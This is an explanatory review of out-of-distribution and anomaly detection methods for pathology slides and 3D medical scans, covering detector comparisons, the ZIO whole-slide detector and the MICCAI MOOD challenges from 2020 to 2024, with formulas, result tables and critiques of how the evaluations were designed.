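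The design leaves some differences between the two groups. For BreakHis, Oh and colleagues split the ID images 4:1 into training and test sets, but don't say whether they kept each patient's images together. If they didn't, the ID test set would contain patients from the training set, while the unseen tumours would mostly come from new patients. A detector could then succeed partly by recognising individual patients' tissue. This is less of a concern for NCT-CRC, where they used a separate validation collection as the ID test set.

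Oh and colleagues also tested whether detectors could find wrong diagnoses on corrupted images of familiar classes. The corruptions, which included blur, colour changes and imitation artefacts, cut one network's accuracy on breast tumours from 96.5% to 62.9%. The study measured detectors by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which rates the order in which images would go to a pathologist if those with the highest scores went first. The PRR is 100% if every wrong diagnosis comes before any correct one, 0% for a random order and negative for an order worse than random.

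The comparison included nine post-hoc detectors and ensembles of four networks. One of the nine, virtual-logit matching (ViM), combines features with logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions is the residual r, and the score is

s(x) = α‖r‖ + E(x)

where E(x) is the energy score and α puts the two terms on a similar scale. An image can therefore get a high score for an unusual combination of features even if its logits look normal.

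Oh and colleagues ran the detectors on several network architectures, with and without pretraining. The table shows AUROCs for detecting unseen colorectal tissue in six of these settings. BiomedCLIP is a model pretrained on medical images and their captions.

| Network and pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN | ViM | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 0.566 | 0.591 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.578 |
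| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.847 | 0.765 | 0.873 | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-50, 19 million tissue patches | 0.818 | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.914 | 0.873 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B/16, BiomedCLIP | 0.840 | 0.742 | 0.865 | 0.834 | 0.879 |
| ConvNeXt-S, 272,000 labelled tissue patches | 0.862 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.894 |

The ranking of the detectors depends on the network. The Mahalanobis detector is last of the five with BiomedCLIP but practically tied for first with ConvNeXt-S. Across both datasets and all 14 combinations of architecture and pretraining, ViM had the highest AUROC in 16 of 28 comparisons, KNN in six, ensemble entropy in five and the Mahalanobis detector in one. ViM is a sensible first choice, but a developer who switches to another pretrained network should retest the detectors.

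Pretraining often mattered more than the choice of detector. Without it, no detector exceeded 0.702 on either dataset. Pretraining on tissue usually helped, but on colorectal tissue most detectors did better with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs than with one pretrained on medical images. ImageNet pretraining appeared to harm ResNet-50 on BreakHis, where its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 73.3% without pretraining. The training settings were probably unsuitable, since ResNet-50 with ImageNet pretraining reached 93.8% accuracy on colorectal tissue.

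The ranking was almost reversed for finding wrong diagnoses. Ensemble entropy had the highest PRR in 15 of the 28 comparisons and MSP in nine. For instance, with a vision transformer pretrained on tissue, ViM had an AUROC of 0.927 on unseen colorectal tissue and MSP had 0.856. On corrupted images, however, ViM's PRR was 30.7% and MSP's was 61.4%. Anthony and Kamnitsas found a weaker version of this pattern on skin images with rulers. Oh and colleagues concluded that ViM and MSP together can match or beat an ensemble, which runs four networks for every image. However, ensembles also improve the diagnosis itself.

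They tried a second ensemble score, which subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of their mean:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

In the earlier example, with predictions of 0.99 and 0.01, I is 0.64. If both predictions are 0.5, I is 0, because the predictions match even though each is uncertain. Plain entropy had a higher AUROC than I in 19 of the 28 comparisons on unseen tissue, although I should in theory suit OOD detection better because it ignores ordinary ambiguity between known classes.

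Oh and colleagues had no detector of their own to promote, although they released the networks they had pretrained on labelled tissue. The main limitation of their results is that each AUROC averages over easy and hard classes. Empty background is easy to separate from tissue, but muscle and the connective tissue around a tumour are harder to tell apart because they have a similar fibrous structure. The averages do not show how well any detector would find an unseen tumour type. The synthetic colour changes also do not reproduce every difference between real scanners.

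### From patches to a whole slide

A slide may contain a small tumour surrounded by fat, muscle and healthy tissue, so a method for whole slides has to combine thousands of patches without losing the few that matter. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, proposed a detector called ZIO that uses existing models pretrained on pathology images and text. These models turn images and phrases into feature vectors of the same kind. The version of ZIO that works with patches has five steps:

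1. For each known class, average the features of phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma". This gives a text prototype.
2. Take one example slide of the class, find the ten patches most similar to the text prototype and average their features.
3. Average this image prototype with the text prototype, giving both equal weight, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the class prototype w_c.
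4. For a new slide, compute the cosine similarity between each patch's feature vector z_p and each class prototype. Average the ten highest similarities for each class.
5. Use the highest class average as the slide's score, and treat a low value as a sign that the slide is OOD.

In the notation used so far, where a high score means OOD, the last two steps are

ℓ_c = (1/10) Σ z_p · w_c, summed over the ten patches most similar to class c

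s(x) = −max_c ℓ_c

Using only ten patches stops healthy tissue from diluting the signal of a small tumour. However, ten familiar-looking patches are enough for ZIO to accept a slide, so it may accept one that has a large unfamiliar tumour beside a small area of familiar lung cancer. A second version of ZIO uses a model that produces one feature vector for the entire slide, so it doesn't need to select patches from new slides.

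In 2023, Linmans and colleagues proposed combining patches by applying a threshold to their entropies. Kahya and colleagues considered this less flexible because the right threshold depends on the task.

### ZIO and its 40 competitors

In the main test, the ID slides came from CPTAC, one of five consortia that together supplied more than 14,700 slides. They showed the two most common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Kahya and colleagues compared ZIO with 40 detectors, including MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM. ZIO had the highest average AUROC across 13 OOD sets, with both patch and slide features. The table gives some AUROCs for slide features, and those of the image prototype alone.

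| OOD slides (consortium) | ZIO | Image prototype alone | Mahalanobis | ViM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer (CPTAC) | 0.966 | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.809 |
| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer (CPTAC) | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.775 |
| Colon cancer (PLCO) | 0.988 | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 0.779 |
| Breast cancer (TCGA) | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.855 | 0.781 |
| Pancreatic cancer (TCGA) | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.807 |

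Kahya and colleagues invented ZIO and also configured the detectors they compared it with. They gave every detector the same pretrained features, but for the competitors they trained a ResNet-18 on those features. ResNet-18 is designed to detect local patterns in images, and neighbouring numbers in a feature vector do not form such patterns. Kahya and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler classifier is more common in pathology, but they chose ResNet-18 because most of the detectors were designed for networks of this kind.

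This choice may have disadvantaged the competitors. The image prototype uses no text and only one slide per class, yet it beats the Mahalanobis detector in four of the five rows. Some of ZIO's lead could therefore come from using the pretrained features directly. The competitors did much worse with patch features. On CPTAC pancreatic cancer, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.618, while ZIO's stayed at 0.965.

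### Results by type of shift

The easiest OOD slides to detect were stained with immunohistochemistry (IHC), which uses antibodies to colour a particular protein and looks quite unlike H&E. ZIO's AUROC on them was above 0.99. When Kahya and colleagues made IHC slides the ID class and H&E slides OOD, the text prototype alone scored 0.147 on one collection with slide features, far worse than chance. Adding the image prototype raised this to 0.996.

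Among H&E slides, the labels "near" and "far" poorly predicted how hard OOD slides were to detect. Kahya and colleagues classed uterine cancer as far-OOD and colon cancer as near-OOD, because many colon cancers have glandular structures like those of lung adenocarcinoma. But with slide features, ZIO's AUROC was 0.937 for uterine cancer and 0.987 for colon cancer from the same consortium. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID slides, it would accept 38% of the uterine cancers and 6% of the colon cancers.

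Some cancers appear in several consortia, so the results also show roughly how much the source of the slides matters. The ID slides in the next table are CPTAC lung cancers, so only the CPTAC column compares slides from one consortium. Each cell gives ZIO's AUROC with patch features, then with slide features.

| OOD cancer | CPTAC | TCGA | PLCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.866 / 0.951 | 0.901 / 0.955 | 0.964 / 0.957 |
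| Colon | 0.812 / 0.987 | 0.917 / 0.967 | 0.963 / 0.988 |
| Pancreas | 0.965 / 0.966 | 0.888 / 0.972 | No test |

With patch features, breast and colon cancers were easier to detect when they came from another consortium, as would be expected if stain or scanner confounded the results. A test using only PLCO's colon cancers would have given an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.812 for CPTAC's. Pancreatic cancer showed the opposite pattern, so patients or tumour samples probably also differ between the consortia. With slide features, the source made little difference. A consortium may collect slides from many hospitals, so even the CPTAC column only partly controls for stain and scanner.

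The tests on other lung diseases were less well controlled. The ID slides were lung cancers from TCGA, while both OOD sets came from GTEx, which collects tissue from deceased donors, so the slides differed in preparation as well as diagnosis. ZIO had an AUROC of 0.976 on lung tissue with harmless changes such as calcification, and 0.973 on benign conditions that resemble cancer. The best competing detectors reached only 0.752 and 0.818, so the change of source did not make the task easy for every detector.

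On rare lung cancers, ZIO's AUROC was lower, at 0.870, and the Mahalanobis detector came second with 0.797. These slides came from PLCO, again a different consortium from the ID slides, so even 0.870 may be too optimistic. Kahya and colleagues also had 623 PLCO slides of the two common lung cancers. Using them as the ID test set would have shown how well ZIO distinguishes rare lung cancers from common ones within one consortium.

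Kahya and colleagues' test on brain tumours uses a single collection, EBRAINS, for both ID and OOD slides. The ID class consisted of seven rare tumour types, and the largest OOD set contained the other 118 types in the collection. With slide features, ZIO had an AUROC of 0.926 and accepted 28% of the OOD slides at the 95% threshold. With patch features, its AUROC was 0.749 and it accepted 71%. They suggest that single patches lack the wider context needed to tell similar tumours apart. They left the competing detectors out of this test because many of them need a classifier trained on more slides than were available. A nearest-neighbour detector would have been a useful comparison, since it could have run on the pretrained features without a classifier.

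## The first MICCAI Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis challenge, 2020

A team at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg ran the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis (MOOD) challenge for the 2020 meeting of MICCAI, an annual conference on medical image computing. When ID and OOD slides come from different laboratories, a detector can separate them without recognising the disease. The organisers avoided this problem by taking all the scans of each body part from one collection and making most of the anomalies themselves. Zimmerer, Full and colleagues published the results in *MOOD 2020* (2022).

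Entrants received 3D scans that the organisers considered normal, and wrote programs to find anything that differed from them. They had no disease labels for training a classifier, so no detectors that need one, such as MSP and ODIN, took part.

### Scans and anomalies

The organisers used two collections that differ greatly in how much normal scans vary:

| | Brain MRI | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|
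| People | Healthy volunteers aged 22 to 35 | Patients aged 50 or over, due for a screening colonoscopy |
| Equipment | One scanner, one protocol | Scanners at 15 study centres |
| Training scans | 800 | 550 |
| Test scans, sample level | 688 | 599 |
| Test scans, pixel level | 542 | 358 |

Some of the abdominal scans may contain polyps, small growths in the bowel that screening is meant to find. The organisers counted polyps as normal because the training scans could contain them too. In MOOD, a scan is therefore OOD if it differs from the training data, whether or not the patient is healthy.

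The organisers sorted the anomalies into seven categories. Four affect the whole scan (global) and three affect only part of it (local).

| Category | Extent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Global | Missing slices |
| Alteration | Global | Heavy blurring |
| Medical condition | Global | A rare condition or anatomical variation |
| Corruption | Global | A slight deformation |
| Image | Local | A picture of a gorilla inside the brain |
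| Pathology | Local | An added tumour or lesion |
| Corruption | Local | Changed contrast or shuffled pixels |

The gorilla refers to a well-known experiment in which many radiologists, busy looking for lung nodules, failed to notice one in a CT scan.

Most of the anomalies were artificial. The sample-level test also contained a few natural ones, which at least two people had checked, but the pixel-level test had none. Inserting an anomaly gives the organisers its exact outline, which would be hard to draw by hand around a real disease. But a high pixel-level score shows only that a program can find the organisers' alterations.

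The organisers kept the test scans secret and did not describe the anomalies in detail. If teams had known that the anomalies were brain tumours, for example, they could have trained an ordinary tumour detector on labelled scans from elsewhere. The rules prohibited outside data, but a breach would have been difficult to prove. To keep the scans secret, the organisers ran the teams' programs themselves, with a limit of ten minutes per scan. Each team could submit up to ten times, but only the last submission counted. In return, it saw its scores on only four "toy" cases for each body part, three with an inserted sphere and one normal.

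### Scoring and ranking

In the sample-level task, a program gave each scan a single anomaly score between 0 and 1. In the pixel-level task, it gave a score to every voxel. The organisers measured both by average precision:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Here Pₙ is the precision at the n-th threshold and Rₙ is the recall, the share of anomalies found so far. Suppose a program ranks four scans in the order abnormal, normal, abnormal, normal. It finds the first anomaly at a precision of 1 and the second at a precision of 2/3, so its AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.83.

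Calculating a single AP for every voxel in the pixel-level test would have taken too long, because 542 brain scans of 256 × 256 × 256 voxels contain about nine billion voxels. The organisers instead divided the scans at random into batches of 20, using the same batches for all teams, then calculated an AP for each batch and averaged the results. A batch with very few abnormal voxels has a low chance-level AP, but it counts as much as any other batch in the average.

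For each task, the organisers ranked the teams separately on brain and abdominal scans. They then chose the consensus ranking with the smallest total distance from those two rankings. This rewards programs that work on both body parts, but it ignores the size of the gaps between teams.

### Foreign patch interpolation

The winning entry in both tasks was foreign patch interpolation (FPI), a form of synthetic-anomaly training. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation*, describe the following procedure:

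1. Take a slice A from one normal scan and the slice B at the same position in another person's scan.
2. Choose a square at random, with a width between 10% and 40% of the image.
3. Choose a mixing factor α between 0 and 1, and blend the two slices inside the square: A′ᵢ = (1 − α)Aᵢ + αBᵢ.
4. Label each pixel i inside the square with α, and all other pixels with 0. Pixels that are identical in A and B also get 0.
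5. Show the network only the blended slice A′ and train it to predict the labels.

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B, and α is 0.25, its new brightness is 0.5 and its label is 0.25. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the label αᵢ and the network's prediction fᵢ:

L = −αᵢ log fᵢ − (1 − αᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ)

This is lowest when fᵢ = αᵢ. The network never receives B on its own, so it has to estimate from the surrounding anatomy how foreign the square looks. At test time it receives an unaltered scan, and its predicted α for each pixel is the anomaly score.

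Tan and colleagues also trained two simpler versions. In one, α was always 0 or 1, so every swap was complete. In the other, α varied but the label was 1 for any amount of mixing. Neither version detected the team's own test anomalies well. The network therefore needed both to train on subtle examples and to estimate how strong the mixture was. Restricting α to five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) worked about as well as using continuous values.

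A network trained in this way might learn to find the edges of pasted squares instead of unusual anatomy. Tan and colleagues tested FPI on brain scans that they had rotated or blurred, which contain no pasted edges, and it still responded strongly. FPI therefore probably detects more than edges, but some of its lead in the challenge may still be because its training squares resemble the organisers' artificial anomalies.

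### The other entries

Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2020), in *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders*, describe an entry that looks for improbable patterns in a compressed version of the image. A vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) divides a brain slice into a 20 × 20 grid and represents each cell by one of 128 learned codes, a little like describing a picture with a fixed set of tiles. A second network, the autoregressive prior, learns how likely each code is, given the codes before it:

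p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)

The team used this second network because a VQ-VAE with enough codes could also reconstruct abnormal regions, which made reconstruction error an unreliable measure of whether a slice was abnormal. The sample-level score adds up −log p for only the codes where this value is above 7 (a probability below about 0.001). If four codes have values of 2, 3, 8 and 9, the score is 8 + 9 = 17. The threshold prevents hundreds of slightly unusual codes from outweighing one highly unusual region.

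To locate an anomaly, the program replaces every code whose value is above 5 with a new one drawn from the prior, then turns the codes back into an image. It makes 15 of these "restorations" and takes a weighted average of their differences from the original slice. It often misses anomalies close to normal brightness, because replacing them changes the pixels very little.

Canon Medical Research Europe averaged the scores of two networks, a denoising autoencoder and a network trained to outline varied synthetic anomalies. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the Canon team, explains how the denoising autoencoder works. In training, it receives a normal image with added noise and learns to recover the original. At test time, it receives a scan without added noise, and the anomaly score is the difference between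 the scan and the network's output, because the network tends to remove unfamiliar structures as if they were noise.

This works well only if the noise is coarse. Kascenas and colleagues drew random values on a small grid, such as 16 × 16, and enlarged it to the 128 × 128 pixels of a brain slice. Each value then covers a patch about 8 pixels, or 13 mm, wide, which produces soft blotches roughly the size of a small lesion. Detection was much worse with separate noise for every pixel, probably because learning to remove fine grain doesn't prepare a model well for removing a tumour. The challenge paper does not specify which noise Canon used in 2020.

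Two more teams relied on reconstruction. The team from China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) trained a network to fill in masked parts of the image, with outlines from a Canny edge detector as an additional input. The team listed as Nina Tuluptceva trained three autoencoders, one for each direction through the scan, and compared images by their features in another network instead of pixel by pixel. Two other teams, identified in the paper as A1 and A2, chose to remain anonymous.

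Victor Saase entered a linear method without any neural network. It aligns each brain to a standard atlas, so that a given voxel shows about the same place in everyone, and standardises the brightness. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the healthy training scans, the part of a new scan x that no combination of healthy scans can reproduce is

r = x − VVᵀx

The sample-level score is the length of the residual r. Suppose scans have only three voxels and healthy scans vary only in the first two. A new scan (3, 4, 2) then has a residual of (0, 0, 2) and a score of 2. The large values in the first two voxels don't raise the score, because a mixture of healthy scans can produce them. Saase and his colleagues argued in *Simple statistical methods for unsupervised brain anomaly detection on MRI* (2020) that such methods can compete with deep learning.

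### Results

At sample level, the APs were:

| Rank | Team | Kind of detector | Brain | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FPI | Synthetic anomalies | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| 2 | Naval Marimont and Tarroni | VQ-VAE with a prior | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| 3 | Canon | Denoising and synthetic anomalies | 0.845 | 0.871 |
| 4 | NUDT | Reconstruction of masked images | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| 5 | Nina Tuluptceva | Reconstruction, compared by features | 0.840 | 0.861 |
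| 6 | A1 | Not disclosed | 0.831 | 0.780 |
| 7 | Victor Saase | Linear projection | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| 7 | A2 | Not disclosed | 0.634 | 0.816 |

At pixel level, they were:

| Rank | Team | Brain | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FPI | 0.449 | 0.394 |
| 2 | Canon | 0.416 | 0.288 |
| 3 | Nina Tuluptceva | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| 3 | Naval Marimont and Tarroni | 0.273 | 0.217 |
| 5 | NUDT | 0.201 | 0.239 |
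| 6 | Victor Saase | 0.204 | 0.014 |
| 7 | A1 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| 8 | A2 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

FPI led clearly in three of the four columns. In the fourth, sample-level detection on the abdomen, NUDT came first by 0.002, and the top five teams were within 0.015 of each other. But NUDT was seventh on the brain and finished fourth overall. Averaging each team's brain and abdomen ranks reproduces the final order in both tasks, including the ties.

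With 599 abdominal scans, changing the scores of a handful could reorder the top five. The challenge's design document, *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge* (2020), describes a plan to check the stability of the ranking by bootstrapping, which repeats the ranking on random resamples of the test scans. The published tables contain no confidence intervals, so it is safest to treat those five as tied on the abdomen. FPI's lead of 0.089 on the brain is much less likely to be due to sampling chance.

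Saase's linear method beat NUDT and A2 on the brain at sample level, and was within 0.01 of the Tuluptceva autoencoders at pixel level. On the abdomen it came last at sample level and joint last at pixel level. A linear method compares the same voxel across people, which makes sense for well-aligned brains of young adults, but in the abdomen the same voxel may show bowel in one person and fat in another.

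Only eight of the 65 registered participants produced a valid entry, which is too few to rank families of detectors. Each entry combined a type of detector with its own network, preprocessing and rule for turning voxel scores into a scan score, and any of these could have determined its ranking. The three entries based mainly on reconstruction or restoration had sample-level APs of 0.792, 0.840 and 0.873 on the brain, so teams with broadly similar approaches got quite different results. Canon's entry averaged two kinds of detector, and it is unclear from its scores which helped more. Every team also processed the scans as 2D slices, so the challenge did not test whether a 3D network would do better.

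### Why APs from different tests are hard to compare

FPI's sample-level AP was 0.962 on the brain and 0.874 on the abdomen, but it did not necessarily work better on brains. The chance level of AP equals the share of abnormal scans, which the organisers did not disclose for either test. In the design document, they wrote only that they could keep this share between one half and two thirds.

Even within this range, prevalence can have a large effect on AP. Suppose the scores of normal and abnormal scans follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 1, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.76 at any prevalence, but the AP rises from about 0.75 when half the scans are abnormal to about 0.85 when two thirds are. A detector's AP could therefore rise by 0.10, more than the difference between FPI's two scores, without the detector separating the scans any better.

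In their own test, Tan and colleagues reserved 30% of the challenge's training scans for artificial anomalies and 10% as normal cases, so three quarters of the test scans were abnormal. On the brain scans, an ordinary autoencoder did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.495, yet its AP was 0.762, which looks respectable beside the challenge results.

Because abnormal voxels are so rare, FPI's pixel-level AP of 0.449 on the brain is far above chance, whereas a sample-level AP of 0.449 would probably be below chance. A2's pixel-level AP was 0.002 on the brain and 0.014 on the abdomen. If A2 was guessing in both tests, the chance level was seven times higher on the abdomen. Teams tested on the same scans can still be compared, since prevalence is the same for all of them.

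Pixel-level AUROC would have had a different weakness. In Tan and colleagues' test, the autoencoder had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.870 on brain scans but an AP of 0.012. Much of a brain scan is blank background, which any autoencoder reproduces almost perfectly, and these easy voxels raise the AUROC even though they don't help locate the anomaly.

### Anomaly type, size and contrast

To compare categories more fairly, Zimmerer and colleagues made a separate test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans and a fixed number of scans in each subcategory. At sample level, the median entry did better on every global category than on any local one. It also did better on anomalies that people had judged easy to see. Of the global anomalies it reliably detected, most imitated a failed scan or a damaged file, which a radiologist would notice at a glance.

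Local anomalies are harder partly because a scan's score summarises millions of voxel scores. Canon, for instance, took the average. If normal voxels have an average score of 0.02 and an anomaly scores 0.9 but fills only 0.1% of the scan, the average rises from 0.0200 to 0.0209. Ordinary differences between patients can easily be larger. Tan and colleagues gave the same explanation for the near-chance scores of the autoencoders in their test.

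At pixel level, the median entry beat a constant guess on most kinds of brain anomaly. On abdominal scans, it clearly beat a constant guess on only a few kinds, mostly corruptions. Even on simple inserted shapes, the median AP was about 0.8 for the brain and 0.4 for the abdomen, though prevalence may explain part of this difference. Zimmerer and colleagues note that abdominal scans vary more between patients and contain more organs, and that most teams developed their programs on brain scans first.

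The organizers also placed an artificial shape at a fixed position and changed one property at a time. Most entries detected the shape better when it was larger and when its brightness was further from the middle of the range. The leading entries had high APs for very dark and very bright shapes and low APs in between. Most entries detected bright shapes better than dark ones, probably because they had learned from the black background that a value of 0 is normal.

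### How much reading the detectors could save

A detector could save a radiologist time by picking out the scans that need attention. Zimmerer and colleagues therefore treated OOD as the positive class, set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the abnormal scans, and measured the share of normal scans that it also flagged. For some destructions and global corruptions, the best detectors flagged no normal scans. For most other anomalies, especially the local and medical ones, a radiologist would still have to inspect more than half of the scans to find 95% of the anomalies.

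Halving the total is a demanding target when anomalies are common. If π is the share of abnormal scans, the share that the radiologist has to inspect is

0.95π + FPR × (1 − π)

If half the scans are abnormal, a detector that catches 95% of them with no false positives still leaves 47.5% of all scans to inspect, so halving the work requires an FPR of 5% or less. An FPR of 50% would leave 72.5%. In a clinic where only 2% of scans are abnormal, the same FPR would nearly halve the work, leaving 51%. The result is still discouraging for clinical use, since the detector would also miss one abnormal scan in 20, but how discouraging it is depends on how common the anomalies are.

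Zimmerer and colleagues also calculated the result of choosing the best entry for each kind of anomaly, which no hospital could do in advance. Performance varied so much between entries and anomalies that the organisers declined to recommend any of the detectors for general use.

### Spheres and cubes as a substitute for the hidden test

A developer without access to the hidden test needs another way to compare detectors. Zimmerer and colleagues made 100 abnormal scans by inserting spheres or cubes of random brightness, and ranked the eight entries on them. They compared this ranking with the real one using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of teams. If the two rankings agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D, then, without ties,

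τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. Eight teams form 28 pairs, so the number of agreements follows from each published value:

| Task | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, sample level | 0.357 | 19 of 28 |
| Abdomen, sample level | 0.642 | 23 of 28 |
| Brain, pixel level | 0.500 | 21 of 28 |
| Abdomen, pixel level | 1.000 | 28 of 28 |

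The correlation is strong only for the abdomen, although the paper's abstract calls it strong without that limit. Two random rankings of eight teams would agree on at least 19 pairs about 14% of the time and on at least 21 pairs about 5% of the time. The perfect match on the abdomen at pixel level had a 1 in 40,320 probability of occurring by chance. However, most entries detected little on the abdomen apart from corruptions, so the real test there may have measured an ability fairly similar to finding a sphere.

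Naval Marimont and Tarroni tuned their thresholds on only the organisers' toy cases, and still came second at sample level and joint third at pixel level. Most of the other leading teams had built their own, more elaborate test sets. Simple shapes therefore seem useful for rejecting a weak detector, since one that misses a bright sphere is unlikely to find a faint lesion. They are less suitable for choosing between two good detectors, particularly on brain scans, where the rankings differed on seven to nine of the 28 pairs.

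### Real lesions

Tan and colleagues also tested FPI on DeepLesion, a collection of CT scans from 4,427 patients with lesions in many parts of the body. They trained it on slices without a marked lesion, then tested it on 116,026 such slices and 4,831 with a lesion. They compared it with a supervised network trained on marked lesions and with several reconstruction-based detectors, including one similar to Naval Marimont and Tarroni's.

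| Detector | AUROC, whole slice | AUROC, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder (MMD-VAE) | 0.419 | 0.635 |
| VQ-VAE with restoration | 0.469 | 0.664 |
| Generative adversarial network | 0.501 | 0.618 |
| FPI | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| Supervised network | 0.554 | 0.923 |

FPI was the best detector trained without lesion labels, but its AUROC of 0.648 was far below the 0.932 it reached on the team's artificial brain anomalies. Some of the drop may be because DeepLesion covers many body regions and its "normal" slices can contain unmarked lesions. The autoencoders did worse than chance on whole slices, partly because they reconstruct fine lung detail badly and lungs were common among the normal slices. The supervised network's low score on whole slices is not a fair measure of what labels can achieve, because its training set contained no lesion-free slices.

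*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025) later compared detectors on brain MRI scans from many centres. Reconstruction-based methods, especially those inspired by diffusion models, were best at outlining lesions, while feature-based methods were more robust to shifts in the data, so the comparison did not confirm that reconstruction is the weaker approach. Adding healthy brain scans to the training data brought only modest gains, although Zimmerer and colleagues had suggested that the abdominal entries might have needed more training scans.

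## Later editions of the MICCAI challenge and training on synthetic anomalies

FPI won the 2020 challenge with a network trained to find squares blended into normal scans. The winners in 2021 and 2022 also trained on artificial defects, but used 3D networks and more varied defects. The organisers also made most of the test anomalies artificially, so critics have questioned whether winning the challenge shows that a detector is good at finding disease.

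### Changes to the test and the scoring

The organisers used the same two collections, with the same numbers of training and test scans, in 2020, 2022 and 2024. In 2021 they introduced new synthetic anomalies and put more emphasis on clinically relevant ones that the 2020 entries had handled badly. *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2022*, the design document for the following year, reports that the 2021 entries were more evenly matched and did better on medical conditions, but that overall performance was "still far from medical relevancy". It is hard to tell how much the detectors had improved, because the test anomalies had changed too. Running FPI again on the 2021 test would have helped to separate the two effects.

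In 2022 the organisers kept the categories of anomaly and replaced some of the synthetic examples. They still ranked entries by AP, but reduced the submission limit from ten in total to three per task. Participation stayed low. For both 2022 and 2024, the organisers expected about 70 registrations and ten submissions, based on earlier years.

The biggest change came in 2023, when the organisers stopped using AP for the localisation task and began counting whole anomalies. *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* describes the procedure:

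1. Convert the voxel scores into a map of normal and abnormal voxels. Teams can submit such a map themselves. Otherwise, the organisers use the threshold that works best on a set of simple toy scans.
2. Group connected abnormal voxels into objects. Discard any object less than half the size of the smallest anomaly in the test set or more than twice the size of the largest.
3. Count an anomaly as found if the centre of a predicted object lies inside its convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that encloses it) and their sizes differ by no more than a factor of two.
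4. Add up the anomalies found (TP), the predicted objects that match no anomaly (FP) and the anomalies missed (FN) over all scans, and calculate

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The organisers made this change because AP gives large anomalies too much weight. Suppose a test set contains one tumour of 9,000 voxels and ten small lesions of 100 voxels each. A program that detects only the tumour finds 90% of the abnormal voxels but only one of the 11 anomalies. With no false positives, its F1 is 2/(2 + 10), or 0.17.

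A radiologist judged the matching rule reasonable, but it can be harsh. A program that marks only the middle 40% of a tumour's volume gets both a false positive and a miss, which is a worse score than if it had marked nothing. Discarding objects by size also uses information that a hospital would not have, since nobody knows in advance how large an unexpected finding will be.

The 2024 document is inconsistent about whether the localisation test contained any real disease. Its summary lists both natural and synthetic anomalies, but its annotation section describes only synthetic ones. The sample-level test included a few natural conditions, although most of its anomalies were synthetic.

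MICCAI's *Satellite Events* (2025), the programme of workshops and challenges at that year's conference, lists a MOOD session scheduled for 23 September 2025 in Daejeon, South Korea, but does not name the participants or winners. It is unclear whether another edition followed in 2026.

### How the 2022 winner made its anomalies

Cho, Kang and Park won the 2021 challenge with a method that cut patches from normal scans, altered and deformed them, and pasted them into other scans. They replaced FPI's 2D network with a 3D U-Net, which shrinks a scan to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it to label every voxel.

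In *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge*, Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2023) describe their winning 2022 entry, which developed this approach further. Their 2020 method located anomalies by replacing improbable parts of a scan and measuring the difference from the original. This works poorly when an anomaly is about as bright as healthy tissue. A network trained to outline synthetic anomalies can use texture and shape as well as brightness.

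Their program creates each training example as follows:

1. *Texture.* It keeps a bank of 3D patches cut from normal scans and picks one at random. It adds noise to the patch, shifts its brightness and rotates it. Each scan used in training also contributes a new patch to the bank, so the network cannot memorise a fixed set.
2. *Shape.* It selects a cuboid, a sphere or one of 300 irregular shapes, then rotates it or distorts it in other ways.
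3. *Position and strength.* It places the shape at random and draws a mixing factor α between 0.3 and 1. In brain scans, it creates anomalies only in the foreground, not in the black background.
4. *Edges.* For half of the networks in the final entry, it blurs the shape so that the anomaly fades into its surroundings.

The irregular shapes come from a simulated brush that wanders through an empty 3D grid. The brush is a sphere with position p and radius r, both of which change by small random amounts at every step:

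pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + Δp

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + Δr

The program draws each change from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. All the voxels the brush touches form the shape, which can have bulges, narrow necks and branches. Naval Marimont and Tarroni varied the number of steps, the initial radius and the size of the changes, and obtained both compact and spread-out shapes.

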